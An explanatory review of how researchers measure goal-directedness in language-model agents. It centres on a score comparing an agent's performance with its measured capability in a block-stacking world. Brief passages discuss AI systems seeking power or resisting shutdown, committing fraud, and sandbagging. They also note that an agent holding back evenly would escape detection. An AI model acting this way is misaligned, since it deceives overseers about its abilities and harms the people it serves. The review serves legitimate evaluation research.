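# Continuous quantitative measures of goal-directedness in language-model agents

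## What it means to pursue a goal to a degree

Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system acts to bring about a goal. Psychologists study it in people and animals, and philosophers treat it as part of what makes something an agent. Since 2018, artificial intelligence researchers have tried to quantify it, lately for language-model agents.

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes an agent as a system built on a language model, with a goal and the tools to pursue it, and says that an agent can plan as well as answer queries as a chatbot does. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tests models in a toy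 world of blocks. The model can reason in writing at any length before it issues a command, such as measuring a block or stacking one block on another. It then receives the new state of the blocks and issues its next command.

Nearly every proposed measure uses the same three terms from decision theory and machine learning, and one small example illustrates all three. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse at the centre of a grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right, and the mouse can see which side it is on.

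- A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. "Go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, away from it with probability 0.2" is a complete policy for this mouse.
- A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number saying how much the agent wants it. Here it is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, so the mouse can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that tossed a coin could expect 0.
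- The *return* is the total reward a policy earns in a task. If the mouse plays ten rounds for one point per piece of cheese, its expected return is 8, against 5 for the coin-tosser.

Whoever sets the task chooses the rewards, and therefore how the return is calculated. A utility function can also be a guess about what the agent is pursuing, which may be unrelated to the task. For example, a mouse that always flees from the cheese earns a return of zero, but the utility function above with its signs reversed describes the mouse's behavior perfectly.

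### Being able, applying oneself and succeeding

Suppose two students sit the same exam. One could get 90 marks out of 100 but can't be bothered, skims the questions, leaves early and gets 55. The other could get at most 50, works until the last minute and gets 50. The first student has a slightly higher mark and far more ability, but the second came closer to the best mark they could have got. Goal-directedness concerns this last comparison, between what each student did and what that student could have done.

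Capability is whether a system can achieve a goal, goal-directedness is whether it applies itself to the goal, and success is whether it achieves it. Everitt and colleagues criticize AI research for often using success as a stand-in for goal-directedness, although success arguably reveals more about capability. They define goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". In their main example, a model has to find the height of a block with a noisy measuring tool. When this is the whole task, most models measure repeatedly and estimate the height reasonably well. When it is only the first step in building a tower, they do much worse because they fail to use a skill they still have. Everitt and colleagues calculate a score by dividing how far an agent's performance exceeds random by how far it would exceed random if the agent fully used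 its capabilities, so a clumsy agent that does its best can still get the full score.

Psychologists have ways of separating effort from success in people. Everitt and colleagues mention one, the anagram persistence test, in which subjects try to make words out of sets of letters. Some sets contain no word, so nobody can succeed on them, and the tester records how long people keep trying.

A teacher can't observe the 90, which is what the lazy student could have done, and has to infer it from another occasion when the student seemed to try. If the student was slacking then too, the estimate will be too low and the student will look more diligent than they are. Any measure that conditions on capability has this problem.

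The contrast is part of a wider one in AI evaluation, between capabilities and propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes capabilities as what a subject can do and propensities as what it tends to do. The battery covers 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power. Goal-directedness is not among them by name, though conscientiousness and need for achievement come close. The battery is based on a model from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). In this model, the probability of success only rises with capability, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong, so the probability of success is high within some band and falls on both sides. Suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth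 most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but a very cautious system takes the sure $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, even if both calculate the averages correctly. Across six families of language models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted performance better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

They did not test goal-directedness, but the hill seems to fit it too. An agent with too little goal-directedness slacks off, while one with too much, in an example from Everitt and colleagues, commits fraud when its job is to make money.

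### The intentional stance

Most of the measures go back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of what justifies crediting a machine with a goal. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to work out its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance is to ignore the make-up and assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do, which is how nearly everyone predicts an alarm clock. The intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent. One works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals.

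Dennett claims that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. An obvious objection is that everything would then have beliefs and desires. He raises it himself with the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. But we already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose the desire to fit, so the description adds no predictive power. It adds a lot with a chess computer, because a typical position allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are any good. Assuming that the computer wants to win narrows our prediction to those few, even when we can't tell which one it will play.

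If having goals depends on how well the predictions go, then it comes in degrees, because predictions can be slightly or much better than chance. Dennett also describes a second gradient. A thermostat can be credited with about half a dozen crude beliefs, and the same device could just as well regulate the water in a tank. If it also had eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, its internal states would become more closely tied to heating this particular room. Dennett says there is "no magic moment" between the thermostat and us at which real representation begins, and that the differences are "of degree", though very great.

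A system can be high on one of the two gradients and low on the other. A thermostat is almost perfectly predictable from its one goal, while a stock trader, whose mind is far richer, often isn't predictable in detail. A measure based on predictive accuracy could therefore rank the thermostat above the trader unless it also accounts for how much there was to predict.

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether having beliefs and desires depends on who is doing the predicting. He suggested imagining Martians so good at physics that they could predict human behaviour particle by particle, without attributing beliefs or desires to us. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements, all with the same effect on the market, and only someone who recognises them as orders can see what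 they have in common. Dennett says that adopting the stance is optional, but how well it works is an objective fact. Whether the numerical scores are objective in the same way is disputed.

### A given goal or any goal

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a formula, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better than chance one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a goal. The first of its two versions measures how well a known utility function explains the behaviour. The second is for cases where the utility function is unknown, and uses whichever candidate from a class of utility functions best predicts the behaviour. They illustrate the second with a content recommender that we suspect of trying to influence its users' preferences, though we have no clear idea in which direction.

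Across the field, some scores measure how well an agent pursues a goal it was given, as the fraction score does, while others measure agent-likeness, meaning how well a system fits the description of pursuing some goal, whatever that goal is. For example, an agent told to build the tallest possible tower might instead lay the blocks out in alphabetical order every time. It would score badly on the tower goal and very well on agent-likeness. A low score for the given goal is therefore ambiguous, since the agent may be idle or may be pursuing something else. The second possibility is the worrying one for safety, and a given-goal score cannot distinguish it from the first.

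If we can choose any utility function after watching the behaviour, we can always find one that fits, even for a lectern. A score for agent-likeness that looks for any goal therefore has to restrict the candidate goals or penalise complicated ones, and the result depends partly on how it does so.

### One dimension of agency among several

Some papers equate agency with goal-directedness. *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues) does so for its purposes, taking both to mean acting as if trying to direct the world in a particular direction. More often, goal-directedness is one of several characteristics linked to agency. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) declines to say what is and isn't an agent, and instead names four characteristics that go with *increasing* agency: goal-directedness, long-term planning,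 directness of impact, and the ability to reach a goal without detailed instructions. It defines goal-directedness as the degree to which a system acts as if its training or design aimed at a particular quantifiable objective.

*Understanding Artificial Agency*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, treats a system's agency as a point in a space with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (acting on the world without an intermediary), planning and acting for reasons. There may therefore be no answer to which of two systems is more of an agent. Dung also divides goal-directedness into a minimal and a high level. A system is minimally goal-directed if there are states that it aims for in many different situations and maintains against disturbance. Bacteria and chess programs meet this condition, while tables and pocket calculators do not. The high level concerns how the system picks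 its actions. Under habitual control, it has learned that a certain action tends to be rewarded in a certain situation. Under goal-directed control, it separately represents the value of each outcome and which action leads to which outcome, and uses both to work out the best action. If the cheese in the grid became worthless to the mouse, a mouse under goal-directed control should stop fetching it at once, while a mouse under habitual control would carry on for a while. Until that change the two might behave identically, so a measure based only on ordinary behaviour can miss the difference.

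In August 2026 a Google DeepMind team published a perspective article in *Nature* proposing "agentic profiles" with four dimensions. According to 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, three of them run over six levels:

- Autonomy, from complete dependence on an operator to needing no supervision in any situation.
- Goal complexity, from having no goal to generating goal structures of one's own and interpreting vague instructions.
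- Generality, from no field of application to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

The fourth, efficacy, depends on how much a system can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, reached through an intermediary, or physical. Moderate control over a real car can therefore count as much as great control over a simulation.

The team's profiles of four systems cannot be ranked in a single order from less to more agentic. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but much less general. Waymo's self-driving car is less general than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, but its effects on the physical world are more direct and harder to undo. 凤凰网 notes that the framework is still conceptual and has no working quantitative indicators.

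None of the four dimensions is goal-directedness in the sense of applying oneself. Goal complexity is the closest, but it concerns how elaborate a goal the system can handle, which is a capability the lazy student could also have at a high level. *Active Inference* (2026) raises a different objection. It argues that autonomy and goal-directedness, the two properties AI researchers have usually relied on, cannot provide everything people want from a concept of agency.

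Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want to go inside the model. They object that benchmarks for agents mix up intelligence and agency, and they propose measuring agency along three dimensions of its own: preference rigidity (how constant a system's preferences stay across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking) and goal persistence (whether it keeps after a goal when its first attempts fail). The instrument is an activation probe, a small classifier that learns to read information from the model's internal activity. For each dimension, one probe would read off the current level and another would supply a direction *v* in the space of internal activity. To turn the level up or down, one adds a multiple of that direction to the activity *h* while the model is running:

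*h* ← *h* + α*v*

A controller adjusts α until the reading reaches a target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". An agent running critical infrastructure might be set to low rigidity, low independence and high persistence, while a research assistant might be given more independence. Regulators could then require tests before release, set limits for each field of use, let insurers set premiums by level of agency, and ban systems above a fixed ceiling. They also argue that reading an agent's internals has an advantage over watching its outputs, because an agent can shape its outputs strategically.

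Boddy and Joseph have not yet run experiments on this proposal, which they say needs empirical validation. They build on 2024 work by Yida Chen and colleagues, whose probes could read and change what a chatbot had inferred about its user's age, gender, education and social status. Extending this to agency is a big jump, because persistence is a disposition of the agent itself that shows over many steps, rather than a single fact about the user that is useful for the model to track during a conversation. Persistence may not correspond to any one direction that a probe could find.

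### Why the degree matters

Agents are useful largely because they are goal-directed. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that solving a problem means finding the plans and sub-goals that lead to the result, and that a user often can't specify all of these in advance. An agent fills in the missing ones. This ability also makes agents a distinctive source of risk, because they may choose plans or sub-goals that the user would not have agreed to.

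Several well-known arguments about dangerous AI depend on how strongly a system pursues its goal. In these arguments, almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more money, more influence and nobody able to switch you off, so a system that pursues its goal by any means will tend to seek these things. The reasoning is much weaker for a system that gives up early, loses track of its goal or treats some means as out of bounds. Everitt and colleagues accordingly call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for AI systems using unethical or unsafe means in pursuit of a longer-term goal. It is not sufficient, because a strongly goal-directed agent whose goal includes staying under human control might never use such means, and a score for the strength of pursuit does not measure whether the goal is good.

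It also matters whether goal-directedness emerges gradually or at a threshold. If it grows gradually from one model to the next, weak forms of the dangerous behaviour should appear in systems that are not capable enough to do much damage. Developers can then track a score during training and stop or change course when it climbs too high, and a regulator could set a ceiling of the kind Boddy and Joseph have in mind and see models approaching it. If goal-directedness appears at a threshold, measurements on models below it would give little warning, and the first strongly goal-directed system might already be very capable.

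## The fraction of its capability an agent uses: how the score is computed

Everitt and colleagues put a number on the comparison between the two students. In their formula, the full-use return is what the agent would earn by making full use of its capabilities:

GD = (actual return − random return) ÷ (full-use return − random return)

All three returns are averages over many rounds, because luck affects any single one. In symbols, π is the agent's policy, π₀ is a policy that chooses at random, and Π(*c*) is the set of all policies with capability level *c*. The definition is then:

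GD(π, *c*, *R*) = (E[*R*(π)] − E[*R*(π₀)]) ÷ (max E[*R*(π′)] − E[*R*(π₀)])

Here E means the expected value, and the maximum is over every policy π′ in Π(*c*). The score therefore compares the agent with the best that an agent with the same skills could do, which may be well short of perfect performance.

Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. The possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm, so random choice averages 16 cm. The agent can't see the heights and has to measure them with a tool that is slightly off each time. When it measures as carefully as it can, it builds the 18 cm tower nine times in ten and the 16 cm tower otherwise, so full use of its capability averages 17.8 cm. In the actual task it measures carelessly, builds the 18 cm tower only six times in ten and the 16 cm tower otherwise, and averages 17.2 cm. Its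 score is (17.2 − 16) ÷ (17.8 − 16) = 1.2 ÷ 1.8 = 0.67.

A second agent is worse at measuring. Even at its most careful, it finds the best tower only half the time, which gives an average height of 17.0 cm. Its actual average is also 17.0 cm, so its score is 1.0 ÷ 1.0 = 1. It gets a higher score than the first agent even though it builds lower towers on average. If we had divided by 2 cm for both agents, which is the gap between random choice and perfect play, the first would have scored 0.6 and the second 0.5, and the scores would have ranked them by success.

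A score of 1 means that the agent fully used its capabilities, and a score of 0 means that it performed at chance level, however capable it was. Scores can also be negative. If the first agent always stacked the two shortest blocks, it would average 14 and score −2 ÷ 1.8 = −1.1. Everitt and colleagues call this "anti-goal-directedness". Doing it reliably takes some skill, because the agent has to identify the tallest block to leave it out. A true score cannot exceed 1, because no agent can beat the best policy its capabilities allow. If the second agent averaged 17.5, its calculated score would be 1.5, and we should conclude that we had underestimated how well it can measure.

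The same increase in average tower height raises some agents' scores more than others'. An extra millimetre adds about 0.06 to the first agent's score and 0.1 to the second's. The score becomes unstable when an agent using its full capability would barely beat chance.

### Why divide by capability

An earlier measure without a denominator helps show why this score has one. In the interim report *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024) defined goal-directedness as a model's ability to steer the world towards a particular outcome. They split it into two components, the intention to fulfil a goal and the competence to do so. They gave competence more weight because they were interested in threats, and an agent that can't fulfil its bad goals does less harm.

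Two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were tested in two simulated settings. In one, the model was a buyer bargaining with a seller played by another language model. In the other, it ran a business and had to choose the most profitable set of decisions within its budget. The business setting also had a baseline that chose a random subset of the decisions. GPT-3.5 Turbo did significantly better than this baseline, and GPT-4o did significantly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

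But it is hard to say what explains the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than five errors per run on average, mostly by going over budget, while GPT-4o made fewer than one. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also worse at arithmetic, so it may have been less directed at making a profit, or it may have been unable to add up the costs. GPT-4o also scored low on two tasks, one where the most profitable choices were illegal and another where they went against company values. Arike and colleagues suspect that this was due to its training to be harmless, which is unrelated to competence. A single performance score doesn't show whether an agent did badly because it overspent or because it avoided harmful choices.

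This is fine for someone who wants to know how much damage a model could do in pursuit of a goal, but it doesn't tell us how much of its capability the model used. Arike and colleagues asked how to interpret the size of the differences they found. They also noticed that the minimum of their scale was oddly placed, since random choice scored about 0.5 and a model would have had to pick the worst decisions to score 0. The fraction score sets random choice at 0 and each model's full capability at 1. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had already suggested a similar split, in which what a system achieves is its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently.

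### The block world and its four tasks

Computing the score requires three returns. The actual return comes from observing the agent, and the random return, which an agent would get by acting at random, is simple to calculate. The full-use return, which the agent would get by using all of its capability, is harder to determine because nobody can be sure they have observed it. Everitt and colleagues therefore built tasks out of parts, so that they could test the agent on each part alone and calculate how well it should do on the whole task.

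The tasks take place in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks. The program draws each block's height at random between 5 and 10 cm. Each time the agent measures a block, it gets a reading drawn from a bell curve centred on the true height, with a standard deviation of 10% of that height. About two thirds of the readings of a 9 cm block fall between 8.1 and 9.9 cm. The instructions tell the agent that the readings are noisy, that several readings give a better idea of the true height, and that it can take as many as it likes.

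How much does care pay off here? If two blocks are 9 and 9.5 cm tall, an agent that reads each one once will get them in the wrong order about 35% of the time. With ten readings of each, this falls to about 11%. (Blocks 2 cm apart, as in the invented example, would be much easier to tell apart than the example supposed.)

The agent performs four *composite tasks*, each made of separable parts called *subtasks*. It also performs each subtask alone so that the researchers can estimate its capability.

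| Composite task | What the agent has to do | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Height Estimation |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide all the blocks, whose heights it knows, into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible, and state the answer | Generate, Evaluate and Select Configurations |
| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem and then build the towers, despite disruptions | The same three, and Execution |
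| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

Dividing blocks into two equal towers is hard when there are many blocks, but three blocks can be split into two towers in only 3 ways, four in 7, and five in 15. A model that can add two-digit numbers could check every split, so the Cognitive Effort task mostly tests whether it makes the effort.

In Plan and Execute, each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random different one, and the environment's reply has a 20% chance of including an excerpt from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues added these disruptions because psychologists regard persisting despite disturbance and distraction as a hallmark of goal-directed behaviour in people.

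In one of their transcripts, the blocks were 8.86, 5.10 and 8.17 cm, and the model correctly decided to stand the tallest one alone and stack the other two. It told the program to pick up the tallest block, but the program made it pick up the shortest, which the model noticed and corrected. Then, contrary to its own plan, it stacked the tallest block on the 8.17 cm one, leaving the shortest as the second tower. The model then received an excerpt from the Wikipedia article on large language models, called it a great explanation, and declared its task complete. Its lower tower was 5.10 cm high, when it could have been 8.86 cm.

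When a model departs from its plan, a single transcript can't show whether it stopped trying to follow the plan or is bad at carrying out plans. The Execution subtask helps distinguish these explanations. In this subtask, we tell the same model exactly which towers to build, under the same disruptions. If it still often builds the wrong ones, poor execution is a good explanation.

### From recorded errors to the full-use return

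Information Gathering has only one subtask, Height Estimation. The agent estimates the height of one block and submits the result, and nothing else depends on the answer. In one run, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash took readings of 8.90, 10.47 and 8.41 cm and submitted their average, 9.26. The true height was 9.46, so its error was −0.20 cm. Everitt and colleagues ran each model 30 times for each number of blocks, which gave them a set of these errors for every model.

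They then ran a simulation, which they call Algorithm 1, for 10,000 rounds. The language model takes no part in it, because it is only arithmetic on results already recorded. Each round goes as follows:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the agent's actual attempts at Information Gathering, together with the height of the tower it built. This is the actual return.
2. For each block, draw an error at random from the agent's Height Estimation results and add it to the true height. The result is an estimate that the agent might have reached if it had measured this block as carefully as it did in the subtask.
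3. Choose the two blocks with the largest estimates and record the true height of a tower made from them. This is the full-use return.
4. Choose two blocks at random and record the height of that tower. This is the random return.

Suppose the heights are again 6, 8 and 10 cm and the simulation draws errors of +1.1, −1.0 and +0.3. The estimates are then 7.1, 7.0 and 10.3 cm, so the simulated agent picks the first and third blocks and builds a 16 cm tower. In most rounds the errors are too small to reverse the order, and it builds an 18 cm tower. If it builds the 18 cm tower in nine rounds out of ten and the 16 cm tower in the other, the average is 17.8 cm, as in the invented example.

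A reader's comment on *GDM paper*, a forum post about this work, asked how to compute a score for Information Gathering when it seems to have only one subtask. The score can be computed because the simulation applies the same subtask to every block. The simulation also assumes that the agent can tell which of its own estimates are the largest, which seems safe for any model that can follow the instructions.

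Cognitive Effort needs more steps because the agent can fail in more ways. In the first subtask, the agent lists every way of dividing the blocks that it can think of, and the researchers count them. In the second, it works out the height of the lower tower in a given configuration, and they record the error. In the third, it sees a list of configurations with the height of the lower tower in each, and has to choose the best. The researchers count how many blocks would have to move from one tower to the other to turn its choice into the right one.

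The simulation then combines the three. It draws as many random configurations as the agent listed, adds an error to the height of each, picks the one that looks best, and shifts a number of blocks based on the agent's selection errors. For Plan and Execute, it shifts blocks once more to allow for building mistakes. For the Combined task, it starts with errors in the block heights, as in Algorithm 1, and carries them through all the later steps.

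These simulations only approximate the maximum in the definition. The definition uses the best policy available at the agent's level of capability, while Algorithm 1 simulates a sensible policy that can be improved on: it measures every block with the usual care and picks the two that seem tallest. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, saw that two were probably the tallest, and measured only those two again, three more times each. It then built the best possible tower, at 19.07 cm. An agent that focuses its measurements on the likely tallest blocks could match the simulated return with less work, or even exceed it.

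A similar problem may affect the towers. The agent lists configurations without knowing the block heights, and the simulation assumes that the ones it thinks of are a random selection. In the real task, the agent knows the heights and may well think of the even-looking divisions first. Both simplifications would make the estimate of capability too low and the score too high.

The definition of the random return describes a policy that chooses *actions* at random, which in this world would mean picking up blocks and putting them down again for a long time. The simulation instead chooses a random *finished* tower or pair of towers. This seems the better comparison, since an agent would otherwise get credit just for finishing. However, Everitt and colleagues left out runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. They say that this was rare for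 the larger and newer models and happened occasionally for the smaller ones. Failing to finish seems a clear case of low goal-directedness, unless the agent got stuck through lack of skill, but the score ignores these runs either way.

### What the method takes for granted

We can only interpret a low score as a failure to use capabilities if the agent understood how the parts of the task fit together. Someone who can measure and stack blocks, but doesn't realise that measuring would help with building the tallest tower, is failing at planning. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. In the three tasks with two towers, however, the models needed a hint before all of them reliably understood that their first idea might not be the best. The instructions for these tasks therefore include a statement that solving them effectively requires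 assessing every possible configuration. This also indicates how much effort the task deserves, so the score describes an agent that has had some encouragement.

A more doubtful assumption is that short subtasks require less motivation than long tasks. If the first agent in the invented example had also been a bit lazy about Height Estimation, its errors might have lowered the estimate of its full-use return from the true value of 17.8 to 17.4. Its score would then have risen from 0.67 to 1.2 ÷ 1.4 = 0.86. If it had been as lazy on the subtask as on the full task, it would have scored 1.

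Everitt and colleagues think their results support the assumption. They argue that if it were false, the models would either get full scores or fall short only because the conversation had grown longer, which is known to hurt language models' performance. Most models did fall short. To check whether length was the only cause, the researchers had Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation at least as long as the one in the composite task. The models generally did better than on the composite task, so length did not fully explain the lower scores.

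This is good evidence that the models tried harder on the subtasks than on the whole task, but not that they tried as hard as they could. If they held back equally on both, the shortfall cancels out of the fraction. Strictly, the score measures how well an agent maintains its effort when a subtask becomes part of a larger task. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the error can also go the other way. A larger task might be more motivating than its parts, or might give the agent time to notice a mistake in one part while working on another.

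*GDM paper* suggests using the score to detect sandbagging, where an AI system deliberately does worse on a test than it could. An unexpectedly low score would be a warning sign. But the same limit applies here, because this works only if the system holds back more on the whole task than on its parts. A system that held back evenly would appear to use its full capability.

The method also needs tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks, and one must be able to calculate performance on the whole task from performance on the subtasks. *GDM paper* lists this as a limitation. The calculation is easy for towers of blocks but much harder for writing a report or fixing a large program, where the parts overlap and nobody has a formula for the result. Everitt and colleagues argue that goal-directedness is probably an intrinsic property of a model, so measuring it on tasks that divide cleanly tells us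 something about tasks that don't. Their block-world results partly support this, but they say that a test would ideally cover hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.

Even within one task, a full score shows only that the agent didn't fall short on any of the parts the researchers tested. Dividing the task differently might reveal unused capability. An easy task is also a poor test, because an agent can succeed with half its ability. Everitt and colleagues say that the best signal comes from tasks that a model can solve only by using its full capabilities.

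Finally, the score considers only the goal in the prompt. Developers also train language models to pursue other goals, such as being helpful and harmless, and perhaps keeping their answers short and finishing on time. A model that measures each block only once before building may be pursuing brevity effectively. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, who always trade off the task at hand against background goals such as saving energy. They are right that it is still useful to know how motivated a model is by its given goal, but "motivated" has to mean motivated relative to its other goals.

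### How psychologists separate effort from ability

Tests of motivation in people face the same problem, and one solution is to make the task so easy that ability hardly matters. The progressive ratio task, which Hodos proposed for animals in 1961, does this. Chen, Breitborde and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Motivation with the Progressive Ratio Task*, describe a version for people that Wolf and colleagues introduced in 2014. Participants select the larger of two numbers. They earn 50 cents after 6 correct answers. The next 50 cents takes 12 correct answers, and then 26, 45, 100, 167 and 500. They can quit at any time and move on to the same kind of sequence with a reward of 25 cents, and then 10 cents.

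The usual measure is the *breakpoint*, which combines the number of answers needed to earn one cent in the last set a person completed with the number needed in the set where they gave up. Almost anyone can tell which of two numbers is larger, so a person who stops after 45 answers has presumably decided that the money isn't worth it. But Chen and colleagues point out that the breakpoint ignores everything before the final set and depends on details such as how steeply the requirements rise.

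Another solution, closer to the fraction score, is to adjust for each person's ability. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* does this with a new version of the anagram persistence test. Participants saw 20 five-letter anagrams, 5 of them impossible, and could skip any. A person's score is their average time on the impossible anagrams before skipping, divided by their average time to solve the easy ones. Someone who solves easy anagrams in 10 seconds and gives up on impossible ones after 40 seconds has a score of 4, and so does a slower person who takes 20 seconds and gives up after 80.

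The ratio averaged about 4 in this study, and individual scores ranged from 0.67 to just over 20. Unlike the fraction score, it has no maximum, because there is no limit to the time someone could spend on an impossible anagram. It correlated only weakly (0.22) with how long the same people spent on an unsolvable pattern puzzle, and people with higher ratios didn't report more grit. If people's persistence carries over so weakly from one puzzle to another, we shouldn't assume that a language model's diligence with blocks carries over to very different work.

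Adjustments of this kind don't completely remove the effect of ability. *Cognitive Persistence and Executive Function in the Multilingual Brain During Aging*, a review of research on effort and language, warns that persistence and ability are confounded in many standard tests. Persistence helps most when a task is hard, so a persistent person of middling ability can match a more able one. People's effort also depends on how difficult they find the task, which depends on their ability. Even the time people spend on unsolvable anagrams has a modest positive correlation with general intelligence.

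Everitt and colleagues borrowed from these tests to make two further measures, which don't require an estimate of capability. In the first, the agent has to build a tower of 15 blocks, and the tower collapses when it reaches a height that the researchers set in advance. A message blames strong winds and offers the agent the choice of stopping or starting again. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-4 got to 5 blocks, concluded that a tower might not be feasible in such weather, and stopped. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost a tower of 11 blocks, started over and placed all 15. (The second collapse that a cautious builder might have feared never came.)

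The other measure is the number of readings an agent takes in the Height Estimation subtask. This resembles a progressive ratio task because an agent that keeps going accepts a smaller and smaller gain in accuracy for the same effort. Going from one reading to four halves the typical error of the average, and halving it again takes twelve more. However, language models sometimes get stuck repeating an output because they have just produced it several times. A model in such a loop would take many readings and can't be distinguished from a very conscientious one by the count alone.

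## The fraction score applied to eight language models

Everitt and colleagues calculated the score for eight models, which they queried in March and April 2025. Three came from Google DeepMind (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash), three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Each model did each task and subtask 30 times each with three, four and five blocks. A model's score on a task is an average over all three block counts.

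Each score has a 95% confidence interval computed by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample from the recorded results, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score. The interval covers the middle 95% of the recalculated scores. For the full-use return, the recorded results are 10,000 simulated rounds, which all reuse the same few dozen subtask results. If those results were unusually low by chance, running more rounds wouldn't correct for it, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

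Most models fell short of using their full capabilities on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was also near the top. Several models got the full score on Cognitive Effort, where they knew the block heights and only had to work out the best division. They did worse on the two tasks that required measuring, especially Information Gathering. Everitt and colleagues say that no model was fully goal-directed on these two tasks, but elsewhere that the best two models were too close to the full score to be certain. Some models had no shortfall with particular numbers of blocks, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Combined task with three blocks and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same task with five.

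### Fewer measurements in a larger task

The clearest sign of reduced effort was that every model measured a block fewer times when it needed the height to build something than when finding the height was the whole task. The choice of larger task made little difference.

Measuring less isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent looking for the two tallest blocks has no reason to take ten readings of a block that looks like the shortest by a wide margin. In the transcript where Gemini 1.5 Pro remeasured only the two likely tallest blocks, it averaged 2.5 readings per block and built the best possible tower. Everitt and colleagues accept that fewer readings would have been justified if the models had still arranged the blocks optimally, but most of them didn't.

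In another transcript, the same model had to build two towers from five blocks of unknown height. It measured each block once and got 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm. The program never makes a block taller than 10 cm, so the last reading was at least 1.3 cm too high, but the model hadn't been told about this limit. It wrote that the readings were noisy and that it should probably measure each block several times. Then it wrote "for now, I'll proceed" and built a suboptimal pair of towers. This is very strong evidence of slacking, because the model had identified the better method and could have used it immediately.

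How much does such carelessness cost? The program draws heights evenly between 5 and 10 cm, so we can work out what perfect play and random choice would average in Information Gathering:

| Number of blocks | Average tower, perfect play | Average tower, random choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.25 cm | 15 cm | 1.25 cm |
| 4 | 17 cm | 15 cm | 2 cm |
| 5 | 17.5 cm | 15 cm | 2.5 cm |

With four blocks, a model that could play almost perfectly but scores 0.8 builds towers about 4 mm shorter than it could, out of 17 cm. Such a small loss in height lowers the score this much because even a random tower is quite tall.

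Measuring each block only once also lowers the score only slightly. An agent that does this will often confuse two blocks of nearly equal height, but picking the wrong one then loses little height. By a rough calculation, an agent that measured each of four blocks once and made no other mistake would lose 2 or 3 mm on average and still score about 0.9. A score far below that would suggest a further mistake, such as leaving some blocks unmeasured or stacking the wrong ones.

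### Good builders who built no better

The difference between the score and success is clearest in Plan and Execute, where a model must build its towers despite disruptions. No model did this task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash got very high scores because they built as well in the full task as when they were tested on building alone. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built nearly perfectly in the building test, but their towers in the full task were no better than those of other models, so their scores were lower.

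Everitt and colleagues ordered the models by score and found only a weak trend in how close the models came to perfect play. They also found no strong relation between the score and performance on the subtasks. They take this as evidence that goal-directedness differs from task performance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash maintained their performance at building but not at measuring. Everitt and colleagues suggest that models may be less impatient with a subtask when it comes at the end. Measuring is the first step in the task, and building is the last.

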